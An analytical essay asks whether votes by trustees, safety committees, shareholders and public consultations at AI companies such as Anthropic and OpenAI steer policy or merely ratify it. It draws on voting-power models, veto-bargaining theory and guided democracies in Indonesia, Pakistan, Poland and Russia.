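# Guided democracy as a model for AI company governance: votes that ratify policy and votes that steer it

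## What guided democracy is and why AI companies are compared to it

Guided democracy, also called managed or directed democracy, is a system in which democratic institutions remain and elections or other votes take place, but the ruler makes sure that the votes do not change policy. "Guided democracy" was the official name of Indonesia's form of government under President Sukarno from 1959 to 1966, and writers on Russia have applied "managed democracy" to the system that took shape there in the late 1990s. Such systems raise the question of whether a body governs if its votes change nothing, and that question now comes up about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several of them have set up trusts, safety committees and public consultations alongside ordinary shareholder votes, but some critics suspect that the founders and chief executives still make the real decisions.

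### Wolin's claim

Sheldon Wolin, an American political philosopher, gave the idea its best-known academic form in *Democracy Incorporated* (2008). He claimed that elections in a managed democracy legitimise the state without changing its policies, motives or goals, even though citizens vote freely, officials count the votes honestly and parties replace one another in office. His example was the United States. In an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, in Truthdig's *Sheldon Wolin and Inverted Totalitarianism*, he described the corporate state as "legitimated by elections it controls."

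In Wolin's account, the control operates before anyone votes. His former student Chalmers Johnson describes the methods in a review of the book that quotes Wolin at length (*Chalmers Johnson on Our 'Managed Democracy'*). Campaigns focus on disputes, such as gay marriage, that "are not framed to be resolved" and that draw attention away from economic questions. Campaigning continues all year until people get bored and stop following it. The largest issues never come up, and Wolin complained that no major party had even mentioned the existence of an American empire. Voters can then choose freely, but none of their options would change the policy. Agenda control, the power to decide which questions go to a vote and in what form, is probably the easiest of Wolin's methods to apply to a company, because management and the board draft most of what shareholders vote on.

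The Bulgarian political scientist Ivan Krastev (2006) had described a cruder version two years earlier in *Democracy's "Doubles"*. He wrote that regular elections in Russia served to legitimise power and offered no chance of transferring it. The Kremlin's advisers, known as political technologists, aimed for a result as close as possible to the percentage the Kremlin had planned, rather than the largest possible vote for their client.

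The two accounts differ on intent. Krastev thought that Russia's rulers had built the system on purpose, while Wolin thought that the American one arose unplanned, through a "coalescence of unintended consequences", a phrase quoted in Times Higher Education's *Book of the Week*. Strictly speaking, Krastev's Russia fits the definition of guided democracy better than Wolin's America does, because the definition requires a ruler who ensures the outcome. Company founders, too, might create a powerless committee deliberately, or they might create one in good faith and find years later that its members have never refused them anything. Outsiders will rarely be able to prove which happened, but they can still ask whether the committee's votes made any difference.

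### Near relatives

Guided democracy is easy to confuse with other systems in which the same people stay in charge. *Competitive Authoritarianism*, by the political scientists Levitsky and Way, is the usual reference for the distinctions.

One-party states such as China and Cuba hold no national election that an opponent could contest, so there is no contest for the government to guide. Under competitive authoritarianism, the government abuses state power to tilt elections, but the opposition can still win and sometimes does. Levitsky and Way call this competition "real but unfair" and counted 33 such regimes in 1995. In a democracy with a dominant party, one party keeps winning on a reasonably level playing field because voters keep choosing it, though they could choose another.

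The second of these borders is harder to draw. By Levitsky and Way's figures, fraud accounted for about 10% of the vote in Serbia in 2000 and in Ukraine in 2004, which was enough to alter a result but too little to make voting meaningless. Guided democracy is less competitive than this and close to what they call a hegemonic regime, where democratic institutions exist on paper and nobody doubts who will win.

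Levitsky and Way would not put the United States anywhere near that category. They accept that sitting members of Congress have large advantages over challengers in their districts, but both parties enjoy them, and the opposition can compete. Wolin disagrees, partly about what an election is for. Levitsky and Way ask whether the opposition can win office, while Wolin asks whether anything changes once it does. Wolin's question is more useful for a company, since a company can replace half its directors and carry on exactly as before. It is also much harder to answer, because it requires some idea of what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

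### The terms of company law

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, a small group that oversees the business and appoints, and can dismiss, the chief executive. Shareholders also vote on a few other matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document. The board and the managers it appoints decide everything else. So a shareholder vote is at most an indirect way of setting policy, like a parliamentary election.

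The franchise, or who may vote and how they are chosen, differs greatly from a state's because votes attach to shares rather than people. A company may also issue classes of shares with unequal votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 10, with ten votes each, and the public holds 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, while owning a tenth of the company. Some companies separate votes from ownership even further. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. It has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Another class consists of a single share with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US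 companies file before selling shares to the public, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company that the co-founders own.

A holding of that size can make a listed company a "controlled company", which the Nasdaq stock exchange (2009) defines as one in which a person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's handbook for listed companies, a controlled company need not have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors without close ties to the company or its managers, or a pay committee made up of them. A shareholder with most of the votes for a board seat can fill it even if every other shareholder votes against the candidate.

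Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. Directors of this type of US company must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company. In an ordinary Delaware company, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors may consider staff, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. Public benefit status still gives the public very little power over the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every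 two years, but it only has to send the report to its shareholders.

A Delaware ruling of July 2026 illustrates how much discretion directors have. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash and accepted a rescue loan that would let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation are not bound by the usual rule that a board selling control must seek the best price reasonably available. The law protects their decision if it is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve, and the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better price. The public benefit form therefore weakens shareholders' control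 over directors without giving that control to anyone else, which makes it more important who elects the directors.

In another arrangement, a non-profit parent, such as a charity, controls a commercial company. A non-profit has no owners, so no shareholders elect its board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors.

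### Four kinds of vote

Four kinds of vote are relevant to comparing AI companies with guided democracies, and they differ a good deal in who takes part.

**Trustees electing directors.** A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for a stated purpose and not for their own gain. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, and only they vote. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), they also elect their own successors. Ordinary shareholders, employees and users have no part in either choice.

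**A safety committee's right to halt a release.** OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the non-profit, can require changes to safety procedures and can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A memorandum with California's attorney general sets out this power. Only the committee's members can vote, not staff, investors or the public. Staff assess the risks and make recommendations. Because the committee's power is a veto, most of the time there will be no vote to observe. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

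A shareholder resolution is a proposal that a shareholder puts to the company's annual meeting, for instance that the company publish a report on some risk. In the United States, most such resolutions only advise the board. Holders of voting shares take part in proportion to their votes. People who own no shares are excluded, as are holders of non-voting shares, who at Anthropic are mainly strategic business partners. In a controlled company, outside shareholders can vote but cannot win unless the controlling holder agrees or abstains. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), told Claude's users that buying shares and paying for a subscription would leave largely the same people making the decisions.

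In **user and public consultations**, a company asks its users, or anyone willing to answer, for their views. These consultations sometimes include a ballot but often don't. For example, Anthropic has invited the public to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work in addressing them, but this involves no vote. The company decides whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers. People the invitation never reaches are left out, including many who are affected by AI but don't use it.

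Across the four, votes open to more people carry weaker rights. Five trustees can replace most of a board, while a consultation open to everyone need not bind the company to anything. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how much a vote matters. This does not by itself make the wider votes a sham, and a small electorate with strong rights may still do whatever the founders want.

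### An argument by analogy

Wolin, Krastev, and Levitsky and Way were writing about states. Wolin was concerned with corporations' power over government, not with how they govern themselves. Stokel-Walker asks who at an AI company "actually gets to say no" and doubts that the existing bodies are as strong as they look, but he doesn't refer to guided democracy. Connecting the two subjects is therefore an inference by analogy. Companies and guided democracies both have formal voters and a controller, the person or group that decides policy in practice. The conclusion drawn from these similarities is that company votes, like votes in guided democracies, change nothing.

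The formal resemblance between AI companies and guided democracies proves little. Krastev's central point is that guided democracies copy the institutions of real ones. A parliament that restrains a ruler can therefore look the same on paper as one that does not, and the same is true of institutions within companies. An obvious difference is that Russia's political technologists worked to keep up an illusion of competition, whereas Anthropic printed its founders' 50.1% on the front pages of its prospectus.

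The comparison has to be tested by looking at how someone becomes a voter, who writes the question, what the voters know when they answer it, and what the controller can do after losing. Even these facts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or could raise questions about the trustees' independence. Better evidence would come from a case in which the trustees and founders disagreed, but companies do not have to publish much about such cases.

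## How to tell a vote that steers policy from one that only ratifies it

A vote steers policy if a different result would have produced a different policy, and only ratifies it if the policy would have been the same whatever the result. To tell which kind a vote was, an observer has to judge what would have happened if it had gone the other way. Suppose a safety committee approves the release of a new AI model. If a refusal would have kept the model off the market, the vote steered policy, even though the committee gave management what it wanted. If the chief executive would have released the model anyway, the committee only ratified the decision.

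Political scientists measure the power of a single voter in a similar way. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, define it as the probability that a party wins if the voter supports it, minus the probability that it wins if the voter supports its rival. The same subtraction works for a whole vote:

steering effect = P(release if the committee approves) − P(release if it refuses)

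If management would certainly release a model after an approval, and would still release it nine times in ten after a refusal, the vote's effect on release is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Steering is therefore a matter of degree. Both probabilities must describe the same model in the same circumstances. Comparing the models a committee approved in the past with those it refused would be a mistake, because the refused ones were probably riskier and management might have dropped some of them anyway.

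A result counts as "possible" only if it has a realistic chance of happening. A committee of the chief executive's old friends may have the legal right to refuse, and a refusal might even bind the company. But if there was never a realistic chance that they would refuse, the only possible result was the one the chief executive wanted.

### Five checks

Nobody can rerun a vote, so observers have to judge from its setup whether it could have changed policy. Who chooses the voters, who sets the agenda and what the voters are told largely determine which results are possible. Whether policy follows the result depends on whether the result is binding and whether the controller can rewrite the rules or remove the voters.

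A controller who picks the voters may not need to do anything else to control the outcome. It helps to know who nominated the voters, who decides whether they stay on, and who sets their pay, since an independent appointee may become less independent as the end of a term approaches.

The agenda is harder to check because most of the evidence concerns issues that never came up. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticised researchers for studying power only where people were making decisions. Powerful people can also limit decisions to "safe" issues, and a researcher who counts votes will miss this. Company boards seem especially exposed to this kind of control. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board meetings at 11 companies and found that boards were shown only one option for 99% of the issues they discussed. A director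 who dislikes that option can vote against it or ask for more work, but cannot choose a plan that nobody has drafted. A practical test is therefore whether voters can add items and amend proposals.

Whether a result binds depends on practice as well as law. An advisory vote can steer policy if the company follows it, and a legally binding vote may have no effect on policy if nobody has both the right and the money to enforce it in court.

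Agenda control works differently when voters can't evaluate the proposal. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who knows of several workable policies and proposes one to an approver. In their example, each policy has a value x, which varies at random around an average of 1. The proposer gains x and the approver gains 2 − x, so an average policy benefits both, and the approver benefits from the roughly 86% of policies with x below 2. But the proposer picks the policy with the highest x. With three policies to choose from, the highest x averages 1.83, so an approver who can't evaluate the proposal should still accept it. With four, it averages 2.08, so the approver should refuse.

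The approver is better off if the proposer fears that the approver might understand the proposal. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the approver understands, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, but the approver accepts only 34% of proposals overall. A committee that often says no may therefore be steering policy badly, refusing good plans because it can't tell them from bad ones.

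Management often also decides what the approver learns. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, found that a proposer whose aims differ enough from the approver's does best by revealing only part of the truth, and that a test with two outcomes is enough to do this. A company could do something similar by commissioning a safety evaluation, setting the pass mark itself and reporting only whether the result was a pass or a fail.

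Finally, a controller who can change the rules or dismiss the voters can treat any defeat as temporary. If either step takes a year and a public filing, the original vote may hold long enough to matter. If it takes an afternoon, the voters probably know before they vote that the controller could quickly undo the result.

### A seven-seat board

A formal majority can easily disappear. In an invented example, independent overseers pick four of a company's seven directors, and managers, including the chief executive, hold the other three seats. Anthropic's board has the same division on paper, but the probabilities below are not estimates for any real company. If the overseers' four directors always vote together, they win every dispute 4 to 3.

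Then one of the overseers' four directors resigns, and disputes end 3 to 3. If the rules give the chief executive a casting vote to break ties, the managers win every dispute until someone fills the empty seat. Without a casting vote, tied motions fail, so the managers can't pass a new plan and the overseers' directors can't stop one that is already under way. Whoever controls when the seat is filled has a good deal of power until then. Managers who can enlarge the board don't need a resignation, because they can add two seats and fill both, which gives them five of nine.

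All of this assumes that the overseers' directors never disagree with the overseers. Suppose instead that all seven seats are full and that each of these four directors sides with management on each question with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The managers need only one of the four votes, so they lose only if all four directors back the overseers, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The managers therefore win 76% of disputes, even though each director backs the overseers 70% of the time. To win even half, the overseers would need each director to back them about 84% of the time.

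Real directors read the same briefings and talk to each other, so their loyalties are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, all four side with management on the same 30% of questions, and the managers win 30% of votes rather than 76%. Correlation helps the overseers here because the managers no longer have four separate chances to find one ally. But it hurts the overseers when the managers need all four. If a charter change takes all seven votes, four independent directors would let it through 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), while four perfectly correlated ones would let it through 30% of the time. A shared source of loyalty, such as stock that all four expect to sell after the company goes public, is therefore most dangerous for the rules the company meant to be hardest to change.

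The four could also coordinate deliberately. If they met beforehand and agreed to vote as most of them preferred, and to oppose the managers when they split evenly, the managers would have to persuade three of the four. The managers would then win about 8% of disputes, with the same people on the board. In *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, Zwillinger (2013) extended the standard measure of voting power to teams of this kind to find out how much more united the Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate.

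### Shares of votes and shares of power

A shareholder's number of votes can be a poor guide to their power. The Banzhaf power index measures a voter's power by counting swings, the cases where that voter could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving it. The lawyer John Banzhaf published the idea in 1965, but the scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out much of it in 1946 (Felsenthal and Machover 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*).

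Suppose A holds 50.1% of a company's votes, B holds 30% and C holds 19.9%, and a motion needs more than half. Four coalitions can win: A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three together. Each would lose if A left, and none would lose if B or C left. A has all four swings, so the index is (1, 0, 0).

If 0.2 percentage points move from A to C, no one has a majority, any two of the three can win, and each holder has two of the six swings. The index becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). B still holds 30%, but its share of the power rises from zero to a third because of a 0.2-point shift between the other two. The threshold for passing a motion also matters. If A has 50.1% again but a charter change needs two-thirds, A must find one partner, and the index is (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). Outside shareholders in a company with a majority holder should therefore first check which questions, if any, need more than a simple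 majority.

In the first case, A's own votes steer policy because A could vote the other way, but for B and C the vote only ratifies what A has decided. A counterfactual test of whether a vote restrains the controller should therefore hold the controller's votes fixed and change everyone else's.

A well-known weakness of the index is that it treats voters as if each tossed a coin independently. Gelman and colleagues rejected that assumption after checking it against American and European election results. The criticism doesn't affect the result of (1, 0, 0), because A wins however the others vote, but it is more serious where the largest holder has, say, 35%. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, explains that a large minority holding can bring control if thousands of small shareholders own the rest, but not if a few large ones do. He computed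 the Banzhaf index and its main rival, the Shapley–Shubik index, for a large sample of British companies and found that the Banzhaf index reflected such differences much better. Neither index measures what happens after the count, so a shareholder who fully controls the result may still have little power over policy if the result is only advice.

### Reading a record without vetoes

An oversight body (a board, trust, committee or electorate with a formal right to approve, block or remove) may have power even if it has never refused anything. A simple model of vetoes, introduced by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978, shows why. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) starts from this model.

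We can place the possible policies on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the manager's favourite policy at 1. For an AI model, 0 might mean no release and 1 a release with no restrictions. The overseer's favourite policy is at v, and the overseer dislikes departures from it equally in either direction. The status quo and a policy at 2v are both a distance v from that point, so the overseer will accept anything from 0 to 2v. A manager who knows this proposes 2v if that is less than 1, and otherwise proposes 1.

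| Overseer | Manager proposes | Overseer's vote | Policy after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers 0.2, and a refusal binds | 0.4 | Yes | 0 |
| Prefers 0.6, and a refusal binds | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Prefers 0.2, but the manager can ignore a refusal | 1 | Yes, because a refusal is pointless | 1 |

The voting record is the same in every row. In the top row, the threat of a veto has cut the manager's plan by more than half. In the middle row, a refusal would stop the release, so the vote passes the counterfactual test, but the manager would have done the same thing without an overseer. The bottom row is the only one in which the overseer merely ratifies. In the top row, agenda control lets the manager keep the whole gain from the agreement, because an overseer who prefers 0.2 is no happier with 0.4 than with no release at all.

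In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the general problem, which he called the rule of anticipated reactions. A controller changes its plan in advance to avoid a veto or defeat, and the change leaves no trace in the voting record. Friedrich cited Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British official who could think of only one occasion when public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy. Friedrich argued that officials seldom had to reverse course because they discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react.

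Bachrach and Baratz applied the rule to an American president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. Congress enacts them all, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. They added that people can also guess wrong about how others will react. A manager might weaken a plan to avoid a veto that the oversight committee never meant to use. Even an idle committee can change policy this way, as long as nobody finds out that it is idle.

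In the simple model, the manager knows exactly what the overseer will accept, so vetoes never happen. In practice, managers misjudge, and overseers sometimes refuse a tolerable offer in the hope of a better one. According to the study notes *Cameron*, the political scientist Charles Cameron found that American presidents rarely used the veto when one party held both Congress and the presidency, but vetoed 20% of landmark bills under divided government. Congress had made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. The president's legal power was the same throughout, so the number of vetoes depended heavily on how far the two sides disagreed.

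But any company with a passive committee could use this argument to claim that management takes care never to provoke it. *Veto Power* notes that some European monarchs can still veto laws in principle but not in practice. It would be odd to credit them with shaping every bill they sign. The threat of a veto works only if the other side believes it. An unused veto may therefore have great influence or none, and the voting record alone doesn't show which.

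### Dominant or idle

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran faced the same problem when they studied the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Many observers in the late 1970s thought the FTC had escaped Congress's control. Congress held few hearings on regulators, gave little attention to their appointments and budgets, and often knew little about their work. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran pointed out that Congress would behave in much the same way if it controlled the agencies. An agency that knows Congress rewards cooperation with money and punishes defiance with hostile hearings will cooperate, so Congress will seldom need to hold those hearings.

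Weingast and Moran tested the two explanations by examining the FTC's mix of cases, which each explanation predicted differently. If Congress was idle, the mix should not depend on who sat on the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency. They measured the senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. Those ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses.

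After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC continued the programme the previous members had encouraged. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the FTC's most controversial investigations and its proposed rules on advertising to children. Weingast and Moran concluded that new overseers were reversing the policy of the old ones, and that the agency had not been out of control.

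According to the study notes *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that theories of this kind show how Congress could control an agency without proving that it does, and that they neglect other institutions with influence over it. The statistics also have a simpler problem, because a national mood in favour of consumer protection could have moved the senators and the FTC at the same time. The turnover in 1977 is better evidence than the earlier correlation, because the subcommittee moved much further than the Senate did, but it is still one case.

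A similar study of a company would examine whether policy changed after a change of overseers, such as trustees. If a trustee leaves because a fixed term has ended, a later shift in policy is fair evidence of the trustees' influence. But if the chief executive has just replaced the trustee with an ally, both changes may have the same cause. The absence of a shift proves little if the new trustee wants the same things as the old one.

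Internal records can help where the overseers stay the same. Using board minutes, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of issues, but asked for more information or an update on 8% and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, the board did one or more of the following: requested information or an update, took initiative, or departed from the chief executive's line in a vote. The low rate of disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show deference. Minutes don't cover what happens before a proposal reaches the board, however. Evidence that management anticipated the overseers' reaction is more likely to be in earlier drafts and messages, such as a note that management postponed a release because the safety committee would not accept the original date. Outsiders rarely see such documents unless they are disclosed in a lawsuit or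 an official inquiry.

Open conflict is easier to observe, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023. It shows whether a formal power works against someone determined to resist it. But open conflict is unusual, since most conflicts begin when one side misjudges the other, and it can make a relationship look more hostile than it was in the years when both sides judged correctly. What happens after the vote that starts the conflict also matters, because a controller who loses that vote may still be able to replace the voters and restore the original policy.

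## How guided democracies ran their elections

In March 1960 Indonesia's elected parliament rejected President Sukarno's budget, so he dissolved it and appointed another. He never held a national election under the system he called Guided Democracy, though people often assume it was the original case of managed elections. In the two decades up to 1965, Indonesians voted only in 1955, according to Dürste and Fenner's *Die indonesischen Wahlen von 1987* (1988). Suharto, the general who replaced Sukarno, held six elections, which show much better how a government can arrange a vote it cannot lose. Pakistan under Ayub Khan, Poland between the wars and Russia under Vladimir Putin arranged such votes in other ways, with varying success.

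### Sukarno's Indonesia, 1959–1966

Indonesia's 1955 election was free. SEAsite's *Brief History*, a teaching resource on the country, records a turnout of 91.5% and 28 parties with seats, the largest of which won only 22% of the vote. No cabinet in that period lasted two years. In July 1959 Sukarno restored the 1945 constitution by decree, which gave the president great power and the legislature very little.

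Parties, a parliament and a higher assembly survived under Guided Democracy, but Sukarno decided who sat in the two chambers. He banned Masyumi, an Islamic party that had come second in the 1955 election with 20.9% of the vote, after some of its leaders joined a regional rebellion. He compared his system to a village meeting, where people talk until they agree and elders guide them, and himself to the elder. Sukarno, the army and the Communist Party did the important bargaining outside parliament.

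The budget vote of 1960 is probably the best evidence on whether parliament could change policy. The deputies refused the budget, but their refusal did not last because Sukarno could replace them.

The army ended the arrangement. It blamed the Communists for a failed coup in September 1965, in which several generals died, and mass killings followed. In March 1966 Sukarno signed a document authorizing Suharto to restore order. A year later the provisional assembly removed Sukarno from the presidency. He had set up the assembly and appointed its members, which protected him until he lost control of the appointments and the army purged the membership.

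### Suharto's New Order, 1966–1998

Indonesia's assembly set a deadline of July 1968 for an election under Suharto, then moved it to July 1971. Nishihara (1972), in *Golkar and the Indonesian Elections of 1971*, leaves open whether Suharto caused the delay on purpose, but shows that he used it to build up Golkar, a federation of occupational groups that ranged from civil servants to tricycle-taxi drivers. The army had at first doubted that Golkar could win votes and had courted some of the existing parties instead. In 1970 the government forbade its employees to join any political party and pressed them to join Golkar, which it claimed was not a party.

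Golkar's 63% of the vote in 1971 surprised many people. The historian Bernhard Dahm cites a poll taken in Java and Madura a few months earlier, in which only 37.7% of respondents named Golkar as the likely winner. Nine other parties took part. In 1973 Suharto forced them to merge into two: the United Development Party (PPP), made up of Islamic parties, and the Indonesian Democratic Party (PDI), made up of nationalist and Christian ones. These two were the only opponents Golkar could face for the rest of his rule. The vote shares below come from Nishihara for 1971 and from SEAsite for the later elections.

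| Election | Golkar | PPP | PDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 63% | not yet formed | not yet formed |
| 1977 | 62.1% | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| 1982 | 64.3% | 27.8% | 7.9% |
| 1987 | 73.2% | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| 1992 | 68.1% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 1997 | 74.5% | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Even a heavy defeat for Golkar would not have removed Suharto, because voters did not elect the president. The People's Consultative Assembly met briefly every five years to choose him and set the broad outlines of policy, as Inside Indonesia's *The election* explains. By 1997 the assembly had 1,000 members, and Schiller (1999), in *The 1997 Indonesian Elections*, calculates that voters chose only 42.5% of them. The president appointed the other 575, who were 75 military members of parliament and 500 further members. If every elected member had voted against Suharto and every appointed one for him, he would have won by 575 to 425.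 Even with an honest count, Indonesian voters would have been in the same position as outside shareholders facing a majority holder.

The government still worked hard for votes. Indonesians needed signatures from neighbourhood and village officials to enrol a child in school, move house or start a business. Those officials had to join Golkar and deliver quotas of votes. Government officials also headed the committees that supervised the voting, counted the ballots and investigated complaints. Each party could campaign in a given district on only one day in three, during a short official season, while Golkar's organisers were civil servants who worked all year.

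Golkar was certain to win, so it had to decide how large its victory should be. In 1987 it set a target of 70%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), and got 73%. In 1992 the home affairs minister eased the pressure on local officials, and Golkar's share fell by five percentage points. The drop shows roughly how much the extra pressure had added, although other things had changed too. Golkar's next chairman promised to win the votes back. His campaign expected each government employee to recruit nine new members, and officials had houses, trees and sometimes whole villages painted yellow, the party's colour. Schiller argues that the 1997 landslide damaged the government's legitimacy or showed how far it had already declined, because the methods were so crude and the press reported so many of them.

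Parliament never initiated a law, according to Schiller, and no election put the government at risk. The results did affect how the government treated its opponents, though hardly in the ways voters wanted. After the PPP won 29% in 1977, the government became more interested in limiting political Islam, according to the reference series Country Studies. The PDI gained votes in 1987 and 1992, and then chose Sukarno's daughter Megawati as its leader. In 1996 the government backed a rival faction that deposed her, and the party's vote share fell to 3.1% the following year.

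The assembly re-elected Suharto without an opponent in March 1998. He resigned in May, after an economic collapse and mass protests. In the free election of 1999, with 48 parties competing, Golkar won 22.4%, Megawati's new party won 33.7%, and the old PDI won 0.6%. Golkar's fall from 74.5% was not entirely due to the end of manipulation, since the economy had also collapsed in between. Golkar kept a real following and finished first in 2004 with 21.6%.

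### Ayub Khan's Pakistan, 1958–1969

General Ayub Khan took power in Pakistan in October 1958. The army banned political parties, and a year later he introduced a system he called Basic Democracies. Adults elected about 80,000 local councillors, half from West Pakistan and half from East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The councillors ran local affairs and served as the electoral college for the president and national assembly, so the public voted directly for neither.

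In February 1960 the councillors voted on whether they had confidence in Ayub Khan. He had no opponent and was already president, and about 95% said yes. He treated the result as a mandate to produce a constitution, which he issued in 1962. Under it, the same electoral college elected the president and the members of the national and provincial assemblies.

The presidential election of January 1965 was a more serious contest. The opposition parties, legal again by then, united behind Fatima Jinnah, the sister of Pakistan's founder. She campaigned for direct elections and a return to parliamentary government, so the two candidates offered different constitutions. Ayub Khan won by 49,951 votes to 28,691. The result in East Pakistan was close, roughly 53% to 47%.

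The small electorate helped Ayub Khan. The councillors depended on government officials for development money, and it is much easier to reward or threaten 80,000 known people than tens of millions of strangers. But a small electorate can also turn quickly. If 10,631 councillors had switched sides, Jinnah would have won by two votes. Of all the votes held under Ayub Khan, this one had the best chance of steering policy, if he and the army would have accepted defeat, which nobody can know. By Levitsky and Way's criteria, the election looks more like competitive authoritarianism than guided democracy.

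Protests by students and workers, which began in late 1968, ended the system, and Ayub Khan resigned in March 1969. Under his own constitution, the speaker of the national assembly should have taken over, but Ayub Khan handed power to the army chief, Yahya Khan, who abolished the constitution. In December 1970 Pakistan held its first direct national election. A party from East Pakistan won a majority, the army refused to let it govern, and civil war followed.

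### Piłsudski's Poland, 1926–1939

Opposition parties had more freedom in Poland than in any other case. Marshal Józef Piłsudski seized power in a coup in May 1926 but kept the parliament, most of the parties and a fairly free press. He declined the presidency and governed mainly through allies.

Within months the Sejm, the lower house, tested him by passing votes of no confidence in two ministers. The cabinet resigned, and the president promptly reappointed the same people. The votes were legally binding and the government complied, but they changed nothing because the constitution did not forbid reappointment.

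Piłsudski's supporters formed a pro-government bloc for the 1928 election. It became the largest group in the Sejm but won only a little over a quarter of the seats, despite receiving state funds. The opposition majority then pursued the finance minister over unauthorised spending and brought down a government in December 1929. Piłsudski responded in 1930 by dissolving parliament and having opposition leaders arrested and held in a military fortress at Brest. In the election that November, the bloc won 247 of 444 seats.

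That was a majority but fell short of the two-thirds needed to change the constitution, so the opposition could still use its remaining seats to hold up Piłsudski's constitutional plans for several years. In January 1934, after most opposition deputies had left the chamber, the bloc used their absence to pass the outline of a new constitution. The constitution took effect in April 1935 and concentrated power in the presidency.

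A new election law in 1935 let district assemblies, made up largely of representatives of local government and professional bodies, choose the candidates. The main opposition parties boycotted the next election, and official turnout fell to about 46%. Piłsudski had died in May, but his followers stayed in power until Germany and the Soviet Union invaded in September 1939. During their first nine years in power, opponents in parliament could embarrass, delay and occasionally defeat them, so Poland before 1935 is a weaker example of guided democracy than Suharto's Indonesia.

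### Putin's Russia

Russia still has several parties and a lower house, the State Duma, whose 450 members are all elected. In 2011, the official vote for United Russia, the party that supports Putin, fell to 49%, and evidence of fraud brought large protests to the main cities (Rogov, *Russia's 2016 Duma Elections*, 2016). Parties won all the seats that year through national lists, in proportion to their votes, and United Russia only narrowly kept its majority.

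The Kremlin then changed the system so that, from 2016, half the seats went to candidates in single-member districts, where whoever gets the most votes wins. The Moscow Times (2016) described the change as one of several safety mechanisms to secure victory. The Kremlin also moved the election from December to mid-September, just after the summer holidays. Rogov thinks it wanted a low turnout because city voters were the least loyal, while local authorities in about 15 regions could produce almost any result they liked. In 2016 those regions had 13% of voters but supplied 31% of United Russia's votes, while highly urbanised regions had 49% of voters and supplied 29%. The party's official share rose to 54%, but Rogov found almost no improvement in its support once he allowed for fraud and controlled voting.

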